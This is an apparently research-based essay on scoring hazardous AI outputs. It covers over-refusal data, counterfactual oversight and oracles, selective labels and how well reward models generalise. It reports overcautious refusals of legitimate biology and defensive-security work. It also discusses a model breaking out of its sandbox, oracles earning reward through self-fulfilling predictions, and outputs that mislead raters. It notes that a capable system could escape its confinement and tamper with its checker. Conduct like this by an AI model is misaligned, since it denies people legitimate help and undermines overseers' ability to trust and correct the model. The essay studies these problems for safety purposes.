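The newer Claude version refused more than twice as many ordinary requests as the older one. It was no more cautious about the hazardous targets, since the older version already refused every request involving them. Even refusing all of those requests isn't clearly right, because Weidener and colleagues gave them a legitimate research purpose.

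Almost all of the Claude refusals had the same stated reason, which suggests they came from a policy filter more than from the model's assessment of each case. The results are therefore better evidence of how often flags are wrong than of what the models had learned. The results also predate Fable 5.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The AI refused 12.2% of the time overall. It never refused to help students read logs, but it refused 34.3% of the time when they wanted to analyse malicious software and 43.8% when they wanted to make a system harder to attack.

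Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students explained that they were defending. An attacker could give the same explanation, and an AI can't verify it, so some of these refusals may be sensible policy towards a stranger. But they are wrong as judgements of whether the answers would have been good.

Better filters can reduce these errors, although reducing one kind sometimes increases the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refuses more harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the opposite pattern in an OpenAI model, which answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6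 Astra*, the company's later model improved on both counts.

Wrong flags are much less common outside biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic found very low rates of needless refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on questions about users' well-being, political bias and its general usage rules. Biology and cybersecurity are also the subjects where an output's need for rating and its hazard are most likely to rise together, so the lowest-score proposal is least reliable for the outputs that best fit step 5.

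### Dangerous outputs that somebody needs

A correct flag doesn't always justify the lowest score. A thief can exploit a report of an unpatched browser flaw, but the browser's maker can use the same report to fix it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. It also quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who said the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in bug scans.

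If a developer gave every such bug report the lowest score, training would push the model to stop writing them. Accurate and mistaken reports would also score the same, so training would not teach the model to get them right. A rater who can tell them apart is very useful to Mozilla, which otherwise has to investigate bugs that don't exist.

Anthropic gives similar examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Even a filter that detected dangerous biology perfectly would flag some of this research.

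Developers can make finer distinctions than "dangerous" and "safe". Anthropic lets all users of Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers, because attackers use that technique more. The rule is crude, since some defenders have only the compiled program, but it allows a lot of useful work that a blanket ban would prevent.

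The proposal also assumes that anything unsafe for a rater is unsafe for every user, but users can be better vetted than raters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model with different safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos. An approved vaccine laboratory might properly receive an answer that the company should not send to thousands of contractors. A trauma surgeon may also want a picture that would upset an unprepared rater.

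Giving the lowest scores in training to outputs that are both dangerous and valuable would weaken the shared model's ability to produce them for everyone, including the vaccine laboratory. Restricting who receives these outputs is usually better, because a filter on the public version leaves the ability in place for approved users.

### Tests that depend on being right

Sometimes a developer only wants to know what the model can do and doesn't intend to reward the output. In a test of dangerous capabilities, for example, the developer needs to find out whether a plan for growing a virus would work. Giving every such plan the lowest score would not distinguish the workable plans from the hopeless ones.

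A virology trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the loss. According to online notes on the card headed *Section 2*, participants who had the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Claude Opus 4.6. None produced a complete protocol. In a related exercise on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

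These results suggest that the model brings people closer to a working method but doesn't get them there. A developer could reasonably release it with strong safeguards and test its successor more carefully. If software had given every protocol the lowest score, the developer would have learned only that the model was willing to discuss virology.

Grading of this kind takes expertise. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts. They describe grading by human experts as often the most credible way to score complicated tasks, though slow and expensive. In their model example, three graders award a point for each laboratory step that is described correctly, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the answer.

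Machine graders are cheaper than experts but make their own errors, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report whether they compared the machine's grades with people's. That comparison still requires experts to read at least a sample of the answers.

The standard also calls for developers to publish a sample question and answer, which could itself be hazardous. If so, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the sensitive details out of the published report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for the test in the report. A few more people see the details this way, but outsiders can trust the result without seeing them.

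Blocking by default can spoil tests run by outsiders too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Most evaluators used the model through its programming interface and received refusals. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer. Evaluators who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Counting the refusals as failures would have led evaluators to underestimate Fable 5's knowledge of biology.

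## Does rating a small random sample avoid the danger?

People could rate a few outputs chosen at random while a predictor of human judgement scores the rest. This is a possible compromise between giving every dangerous output a default score, from which a developer learns nothing new, and having people read every one, which exposes far too many people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this scheme and called it counterfactual oversight. He mainly wanted to save time, since people can't keep up with a machine that makes many fast decisions, but the scheme also reduces exposure.

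### How the scheme works

Christiano describes the idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Applied to a chatbot, it would work like this.

1. The chatbot drafts a reply.
2. A predictor estimates how a person would rate the reply, and the chatbot uses the estimate to decide whether to send it.
3. A biased coin decides whether a person will actually rate the reply. In Christiano's example, it comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000.
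4. On heads, a person reads the reply and its context and rates it, taking hours if necessary. The predictor learns from this rating.
5. On tails, no evaluator reads the reply.

The chatbot acts on the predicted rating whether the coin lands heads or tails. The scheme's name comes from the tails cases, where the chatbot follows a prediction of the rating a person would have given if the coin had landed heads. Christiano still wants real ratings because the predictor needs something to learn from, and because people who never rate anything get out of practice.

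### Why the coin has to be unpredictable

Suppose every output has the same chance ε of being picked, whatever it contains. Let P(x) be the share of all outputs that are of some kind x, such as replies about heat pumps. By Bayes' rule, the share of that kind among the outputs people rate is

P(x | rated) = P(rated | x) × P(x) / P(rated) = ε × P(x) / ε = P(x)

On average, then, the rated outputs have the same mixture of topics, lengths and faults as the unrated ones. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano calls this a "formal guarantee" that a learner can't distinguish the two groups. If the predictor does well on the outputs people rate, it must also do well on the ones they don't.

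The guarantee fails if the system can tell in advance which outputs people will rate, because it could then behave well only on those. Christiano therefore flips the coin that selects outputs for rating only after the system has acted. Ratings collected before release become less relevant as users ask about new things, so he also keeps sampling after release to include the new questions.

Exempting hazardous outputs from the draw removes the guarantee for them. P(rated | x) becomes zero, so none of them are rated, however many other outputs are. Two predictors could then fit the ratings equally well even if one gave every weapons recipe the lowest score and the other gave every recipe the highest. The guarantee still covers the outputs that remain in the draw, so the developer could still trust the predictor's average performance on tax questions.

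### One hazardous output every 1,000 days

If a chatbot produces 100 million outputs a day, rating a random 0.001% of them means 1,000 ratings a day. If one output in a million is hazardous, 100 hazardous outputs are produced each day, and raters would see one about every 1,000 days. The chance that they would see at least one in a given year is about 31%. If people rated every output, they would see 100 hazardous ones a day.

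This protects the raters very well, but it also gives the predictor only one hazardous example every 1,000 days. In that time, about 100,000 hazardous outputs receive only a predicted rating. The predictor could rate them all as excellent and still be right about 99.9999% of outputs overall. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, which covers average performance and so does little to limit errors on a very rare class.

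Hazardous outputs can easily be this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The experiment shows that a few samples can miss a danger that appears across thousands, though it can't tell us how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because every request was harmful.

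In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Christiano calculates that if people rate 1% of decisions, a system makes an average of 99 bad decisions before one is corrected. If they rate 0.001%, it makes 99,999.

He also describes an error that random checks rarely reach. An AI is asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check its answer, a person asks about each half of the range, tests whether the two answers are consistent with the answer for the whole range, then picks one half at random and repeats the process down to a single number. If the AI's only mistake is to treat 1 as prime, its overall answer is wrong, but the check has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1.

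### Sampling risky outputs more heavily

The obvious remedy is to rate more of the outputs that seem likely to be dangerous or surprising. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as wanting feedback on a machine's "most interesting and informative decisions". Christiano's *Active learning for opaque predictors* asks how to find them. It considers a predictor that gives equal weight to two explanations of its data, which disagree only in a few rare situations. Random sampling may take years to hit one of those situations, but rating just one would rule out the wrong explanation.

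If the informative outputs are also the hazardous ones, the developer can't get more useful labels without exposing evaluators to more hazardous outputs. The table continues the example of 100 hazardous outputs a day and assumes that the predictor needs ratings for 50 of them.

| Chance that a hazardous output gets a rating | Exposures | Time to collect 50 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | One every 1,000 days | 137 years |
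| 0.1% | One every 10 days | 500 days |
| 1% | One a day | 50 days |

Collecting 50 ratings requires at least 50 exposures in every row. Sampling more heavily only makes those exposures happen sooner, which helps because the system produces fewer badly scored outputs in the meantime. A developer that accepts 50 exposures therefore has little reason to spread them over a century, and one that finds them unacceptable would only postpone the harm by sampling less often.

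A developer can sample some outputs more heavily than others and still get estimates that are correct on average, by weighting each rating by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 outputs a day, including 90 of the 100 hazardous ones, and people rate 1% of the flagged outputs and 0.001% of the others. Each rating of a flagged output then counts for 100 outputs, and each of the other ratings counts for 100,000. But compared with rating 0.001% of all outputs, the ten additional ratings a day increase hazardous exposures from one every 1,000 days to about nine every ten days.

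The weights work only if every output has some chance of being selected, so they can't make up for flagged outputs that the developer never rates. Angell and colleagues state the same condition for their method of estimating how often a model produces harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it produces such answers more often, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly.

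A method that needs fewer samples can still show human raters more harmful answers. Ten thousand answers from the original model would contain about one harmful answer, but if half of the altered model's 500 answers were harmful, raters would see 250. Angell and colleagues avoid this by using a machine judge. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the model unaltered and does more of its sampling from unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. This method would also show human raters more of the rare events it is designed to find.

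A developer can at least choose who sees the dangerous outputs. After an output is randomly selected for rating, a filter can send it to a cleared specialist if it looks dangerous. Every output keeps its chance of being rated, so the guarantee still holds. The only dangerous outputs ordinary raters would see are those the filter missed.

### Persuasion survives the sampling

Random sampling protects much less against outputs that mislead the rater. Suppose anyone who reads the false reply about heat pumps would rate it excellent. Under counterfactual oversight, few evaluators see such a reply, but the predictor learns to predict an excellent rating for it. The system then acts on that prediction every time.

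The scheme therefore reduces the number of misled raters without reducing the reward for misleading them. Each mistake may even do more harm, since one misled rating now stands for 100,000 outputs. Christiano says that if the predictor is good enough, human oversight would also have allowed any failures that remain. Those failures include approving persuasive falsehoods.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

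Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle deals with this problem by reversing the arrangement, so that people read every answer except the ones selected for training. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the selection an erasure, E, and define the oracle's reward as

R' = I_E · R

R is a score for accuracy, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read always gets zero, so the oracle does best by giving the answer that will score well against the facts.

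The oracle must be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score for reporting the true expected value. A common one is −(F − o)², where F is the real figure and o is the oracle's answer. If a share is equally likely to end at £8 or £12, answering £10 gives an error of 2 either way and an average score of −4. Answering £12 gives an error of either 4 or 0 and an average score of −8. The expected value here is the one for a world in which nobody read the answer.

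A prediction that would be accurate if nobody read it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose customers and investors react to predictions. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on those people read.

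An oracle rewarded on published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been right, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That prediction is harmless enough, but *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless, which bankrupts the company and earns the system full reward. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy about the real world to remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

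Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks this approach gives up too much. People ask an oracle for advice because they intend to use it, and an answer that assumes nobody will read it doesn't describe what will happen when they do. He proposes that the oracle report a range of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it can't choose among several predictions that would each come true if reported. His objection matters most for forecasts that many people will act on, and hardly at all for questions such as how much rain will fall tomorrow.

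### The need for an answer key

The oracle learns only if a machine can score the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The developer also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure and read its answer, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second.

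*Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 announcement of prizes for good questions to ask such oracles, shows how a developer might work around the restriction. Suppose the developer wants to know which of a million research projects to fund. It commits to funding two random teams for a year after any erasure and comparing their results, then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. This produces an answer key, but each erasure costs a year's funding for two teams that the oracle did not choose. Everitt and colleagues point out that some questions, such as which policy would give the world a healthy climate in 100 years, take too long to settle.

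Questions about what a person would think of an output pose a different difficulty for the oracle. If a developer wants to know whether users would find a picture disturbing, the answer depends on somebody's reaction to it. A machine can't look up that reaction until someone has seen the picture, which is the exposure the design was supposed to prevent.

Wei Dai, who won the prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, found a partial way around this. People see the question and write their own answer without seeing the oracle's, and a program scores the oracle by how closely its answer matches theirs. For example, Dai suggested asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum.

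Scoring an oracle's answer by its similarity to one written by a person uses human judgement without exposing anyone to a persuasive answer, but it works only for questions that people can answer themselves. An oracle's answer that was better than the human one would lose marks for being different. The method doesn't help with weapons either, because a chemist who writes the reference answer has to produce the dangerous instructions. Dai also warned that an output might exploit faults in the program that measures similarity.

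### Two versions of one training method

In a 2019 essay, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai treats the two schemes as the same method. In both, a system makes predictions and keeps learning during use. A random few of its predictions become training examples, and the correct answers come from a source that the predictions can't influence. Armstrong's "erasure" means that the coin has picked a case for training, and Christiano's scheme is a counterfactual oracle whose question is how a person would rate something.

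The schemes share a method but treat readers in opposite ways because they hide different things. Christiano's scheme hides a predicted rating, which is harmless, and the person reads the output itself. In Armstrong's scheme, the hidden prediction is the output.

| | Counterfactual oversight | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the coin picks | A person reads and rates them | Nobody reads them, and a machine scores them |
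| All other outputs | The system acts on a predicted rating | People read them, and they earn no reward |
| What training requires | Exposure | An answer key |

Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their design safe. He lists several remaining problems. Some are remote, such as an oracle that believes it is in a simulation. More practically, the oracle may perform badly while it adjusts to new kinds of questions, and a rough imitation of human judgement may differ from actual human judgement in dangerous ways. The most serious problem for the oracle is that training may produce a system that pursues something other than the reward. R' determines which answers training reinforces, but it can't ensure that the trained system pursues only R'.

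In the discussion thread *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, Alex Turner objected that the design moves the difficulty into the automatic checker, which a very capable system might tamper with. Dai replied that the checker can be extremely simple if it only measures the distance between a stored answer and an independently produced one. That is a good answer for today's systems, but Dai later conceded that a system able to escape its confinement could change the independent answer instead.

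Another concern raised in the thread was that if erasures are very uncommon, the oracle learns slowly, and the many zero rewards may train it incorrectly. Dai suggested skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer. This removes the misleading zeros but doesn't add training examples.

The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed collection of statements and never on the consequences of its own published answers. This requires no coin flip and, like Armstrong's design, removes the direct reward for influencing readers. But a fixed collection isn't a random sample of what people later ask, so it doesn't provide Christiano's guarantee, and the safety argument depends on other assumptions about training.

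A developer could use both schemes for different outputs. Machine scoring suits forecasts, because a machine can eventually compare them with what happened, and nobody has to read a persuasive defence of them. Random human ratings suit pictures that might be either surgical illustrations or depictions of torture, where an occasional unpleasant exposure is acceptable. Neither scheme suits a new design for a pathogen, because every human rating would reveal the method to someone, and a machine could check the design against the facts only after a laboratory had made the pathogen.

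## How far can a predictor be trusted on outputs nobody has rated?

If nobody rates a new pathogen design, the developer has to rely on a predictor of human judgement, which extrapolates a score from ratings of other outputs. Those ratings are a biased sample, because a filter withheld some outputs from raters based on their content. A predictor that does well on rated outputs may therefore do badly on the withheld ones.

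Data like these have selective labels, meaning that whether a case has a label depends on what kind of case it is. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term with the example of bail. A judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they will turn up for a hearing. A program that learns from these outcomes is therefore trained only on defendants whom a judge considered safe enough to release.

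D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. If a program recommended refusing one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but there was no record to check if it recommended approving a loan the officers had refused. A developer is in much the same position with a reward model, and can test its scores on replies that people have seen but not its prediction that a withheld reply is harmless.

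### Rare labels and labels that never occur

A standard correction for selective labels in medicine weights each labeled case by the number of cases it represents. A developer can do the same with sampled ratings. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy, which settles whether they have it.

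| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsies that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. Scaling up the abnormal group by its own biopsy rate gives about 67 cancers. The scan therefore caught roughly 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

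The corrected figure depends heavily on a handful of patients. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the figure would be 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. The method also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose patients with worrying symptoms, the five cancers represent fewer than 50.

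If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, there would be no results to scale up. Those 400 patients might have anywhere from no cancers to 400, so the scan's detection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) explains that when a gap comes from the structure of a study, neither a bigger sample nor knowing everyone's exact chance of selection closes it. Withholding a kind of output from everyone creates this kind of gap, so another million ratings of other outputs wouldn't narrow it.

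Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing data. If courts assign cases at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the records show how those defendants behave. D'Amour explains that comparing a program with the most permissive decision-makers narrows the uncertainty about the program, and that combining their records with those of stricter ones can narrow it further. A developer could similarly use cleared specialists, who see outputs that ordinary contractors don't.

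But even the most lenient judge can't release someone who is ineligible for bail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible. A model trained on released defendants will still produce risk scores for these people, but the scores are extrapolations that can't be checked against any outcome in the data.

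### How wrong could the predictor be?

Arithmetic alone limits how far the withheld outputs can change the predictor's overall error rate. If w is the share of outputs that the developer withholds, then

total error = (1 − w) · e_rated + w · e_withheld

Here e_rated is the predictor's error rate on rated outputs, which the developer can measure, and e_withheld is its error rate on unrated outputs. Without further assumptions, e_withheld could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total error rate could lie anywhere in a range of width w. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the same holds for missing data in general. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) found the two ends of such a range by filling in the lowest possible value for every missing score, then the highest.

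Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs and the developer withholds 10,000 of them. The predictor is right about 95% of the other 990,000, or 940,500 outputs. Its overall accuracy is then 94.05% if it is wrong about every withheld output and 95.05% if it is right about all of them. The developer therefore knows the predictor's overall accuracy to within one percentage point without reading anything dangerous.

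The same calculation gives a much wider range for harmful outputs. Suppose 2,000 of the rated outputs and all 10,000 of the withheld ones are seriously harmful, and the predictor catches 1,900 of the rated ones by giving them low scores. It then catches between 1,900 and 11,900 of the 12,000 harmful outputs, or 15.8% to 99.2%. The range is this wide because the withheld outputs make up only 1% of all outputs but 83% of the harmful ones. A developer could therefore truthfully report an overall accuracy of about 95% whether the predictor caught nearly all the harmful outputs or missed most of them.

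In practice many withheld outputs are false alarms. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 were harmful, the predictor would catch between 47.5% and 97.5% of all harmful outputs. But a developer that hasn't read any of them doesn't know how many are harmful. It can narrow the range by withholding fewer outputs. If it withheld 1,000 instead of 10,000, and all 1,000 were harmful, the range would be 63.3% to 96.7%.

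The predictor's errors on these outputs matter only when the filter fails to catch them. Filters can miss outputs, and they can fail to run, as Anthropic's biological filters did on its human feedback platforms. If a filter fails during training, the reward model has to score the kind of output that its own training left out.

### Predictions that come out backwards

The bottom of the range is more plausible than it looks, because a predictor trained on selective labels can do worse than a coin toss, which would get about half of the withheld outputs right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this for models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

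Doctors can confirm a dangerous blockage in the heart's arteries only with an invasive test, so they reserve it for patients they are worried about. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had the test to predict which of them would need a procedure to restore blood flow. They measured how often each model ranked a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among emergency patients whom doctors had not tested, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiovascular events over the next 30 days, which means that more often than not they ranked a patient who had an event below one who didn't.

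The cause is how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Normal-looking ECGs in the training data therefore come disproportionately from patients with hidden disease. The model's only input is the ECG, so it learns to treat a normal one as a sign of disease, even though a normal ECG is usually reassuring in an untested patient.

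The effect was strongest for unstable angina, a condition that may leave no trace on an ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those the angina model scored lowest had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of those it scored highest. Models trained on types of heart attack that usually show up on an ECG kept most of their accuracy, at 0.680 to 0.709.

The comparison is imperfect because it uses a different outcome for the untested patients. Some of their events had nothing to do with a missed blockage, and doctors may have considered some patients too frail to test. But Schubert and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation where they knew the truth about every case.

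Ratings could go wrong in the same way. Suppose raters see a random half of a chatbot's technical replies, but see plain-looking replies only when a user has complained. Suppose also that 10% of the technical replies are harmful, compared with 30% of the plain replies that drew complaints and 0.1% of the other plain replies. A reward model given only the text learns that plain replies are three times as likely to be harmful as technical ones, but among the unrated replies, the technical ones are 100 times as likely to be harmful as the plain ones.

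In the simulation, reweighting by the ECG alone didn't prevent the reversal, but reweighting by each patient's true chance of being tested did. The second method required information the model didn't have, so a developer should record why each output did or didn't go to raters, including reasons that don't appear in the text. This problem doesn't arise if a filter uses only the text, because the predictor can use the same text. But if the filter withholds every output of some kind, the predictor has no ratings of that kind to learn from.

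### Do predictors generalise anyway?

People constantly judge things they have never seen. Christiano points out that if he hears someone ask for care with some boxes, he can expect them to object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, without needing many examples of boxes being dropped. Reward models usually start out as language models trained on a lot of text about fragile boxes, and about poisons, so they have some information even about outputs nobody has rated. But Christiano adds that a weak system may need to consult people regularly to predict their judgements well.

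Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested something close to this. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, then trained another version without examples from four of 16 harmful topics, chosen at random. The table shows how well each version handled those four topics. The score combines the share of unsafe prompts the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

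| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier didn't need examples of violence to recognise violent requests, perhaps because it could learn from related topics such as hate speech. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) likewise found that a language model could learn to recognise toxic text, a new category, partly from signs of harmfulness that toxic text shares with spam and negative comments. The classifier did need examples of copyright requests. A request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound threatening, so the other topics may have offered few clues.

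In both experiments, the task was to detect a forbidden kind of text, which is easier than judging whether a text is correct. Results for reward models suggest that this difference matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models mostly on new prompts from real users. The top-ranked model scored 96.7% on safety, where it mainly had to tell whether a reply was right to comply or refuse. It scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the previous version of the benchmark, though part of the drop came from having to choose among four replies instead of two.

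A reward model can lose much more accuracy when the subject changes than when only the wording does. In one set of tests in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a reward model's accuracy was 97.9% on material like its training data and 91.8% when the wording changed. When the subject changed, it fell to 56.3%, little better than picking one of two replies at random. A different type of reward model, which bases its ratings on the probabilities a language model assigns to each reply, dropped to 51.5% when only the wording changed.

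Collecting more ratings of permitted outputs may not make up for this. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a predictor to tell from the record of an AI agent's steps whether the agent would succeed at its task. Adding a second AI model's attempts to the training data raised the ranking score on attempts by an unfamiliar model from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 for familiar models. But on unfamiliar sets of tasks, the predictor did no better than an untrained version, however large the training pool. A reward model in *RM-OPD* (2026) improved on general chat after training in three specialist fields, but only from 59.4% to 61.0%.

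Predictors seem to generalise better when the subject stays the same and the problems get harder. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports that a model trained on easy visual puzzles judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used reward models trained on easy mathematics problems to evaluate solutions to hard ones. Current models may generalise better than these older ones, but the newer results also show large gaps.

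The evidence supports trusting a predictor to detect that a withheld reply is about making a nerve agent. It gives much less support for trusting the predictor's estimate of whether the synthesis would work, which a test of dangerous capabilities has to establish.

### A forecast that nobody can check

In all these experiments, the researchers could measure how well a predictor generalised because they had the right answers. Islam and Surdeanu knew which copyright requests were unsafe, and had only hidden them from the classifier. A developer has no such answers for outputs that nobody has rated.

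Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make a general argument from this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider AI agents that do safety research, including tasks where human judgement is systematically unreliable. A developer could train the agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over. But it would need to forecast how well the skill carries over, because it can't measure performance on the hard tasks directly.

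Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to support such a forecast. Researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict it reliably, or they could find better ways to evaluate the hard task itself. The paper suggests working on both by practising on tasks with known answers, such as questions that an expert can judge and a layperson can't, or research problems that people solved only after the AI's training data ended.

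This argument applies to hazardous outputs, with an important difference. Nobody may be able to say whether an AI's safety research is sound, but a virologist could probably say whether a pathogen design looks workable. The developer has chosen not to ask, so it can still check the predictor's forecast if it is willing to show experts a few of the outputs. It can't do this with material that the law forbids anyone to view, such as images of child abuse in a country that hasn't authorised testing.

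The suggestion about experts and laypeople also fits the way developers already restrict outputs. A developer could train a predictor only on outputs that any contractor may see, forecast how often the predictor will be wrong about outputs reserved for specialists, and then check that forecast against the specialists' ratings. If several such forecasts proved accurate, the developer could be more confident in a forecast about outputs that nobody may read, although those outputs would be more extreme than any in the earlier trials.

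### Which assumptions narrow the range?

Without ratings of the withheld outputs, a developer can narrow the range only by assuming something about them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of methods for such problems, recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range. The table shows this for the example in which all 10,000 withheld outputs are harmful.

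| Assumption about the withheld outputs | Share of all harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% to 99.2% |
| The predictor catches at least half, as a coin would | 57.5% to 99.2% |
| It misses at most 10%, twice its rate on rated harmful outputs | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| It misses 5%, the same as on rated harmful outputs | 95% |

Only the last row gives a single figure, and it is the hardest to believe. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that assuming missing cases resemble observed ones can greatly weaken credibility. To get a single answer, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled, but an output withheld from everyone has no such chance.

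A developer can test the middle rows by hiding ratings it already has. For example, it could remove every rated output about explosives, retrain the predictor and count how many of the harmful ones the predictor now misses. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, the 10% limit looks reasonable, but if it rises to 40%, the limit is far too optimistic. The test should use several topics, including the most technical ones that people are allowed to see. In Islam and Surdeanu's experiment, a developer that had tested only fraud and violence would have had no warning about copyright.

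Another possible assumption is that similar outputs deserve similar ratings. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses this sort of smoothness to set limits for cases that had no chance of being observed. Suppose a filter scores each output's danger from 0 to 100 and withholds everything above 80. If the predictor's error rate rises from 5% at a score of 50 to 8% at 80, it probably isn't 60% at 82. The assumption is much less informative about an output that scores 99. It also suits some questions better than others, since changing one digit in a dose barely alters the text but can make a working recipe useless.

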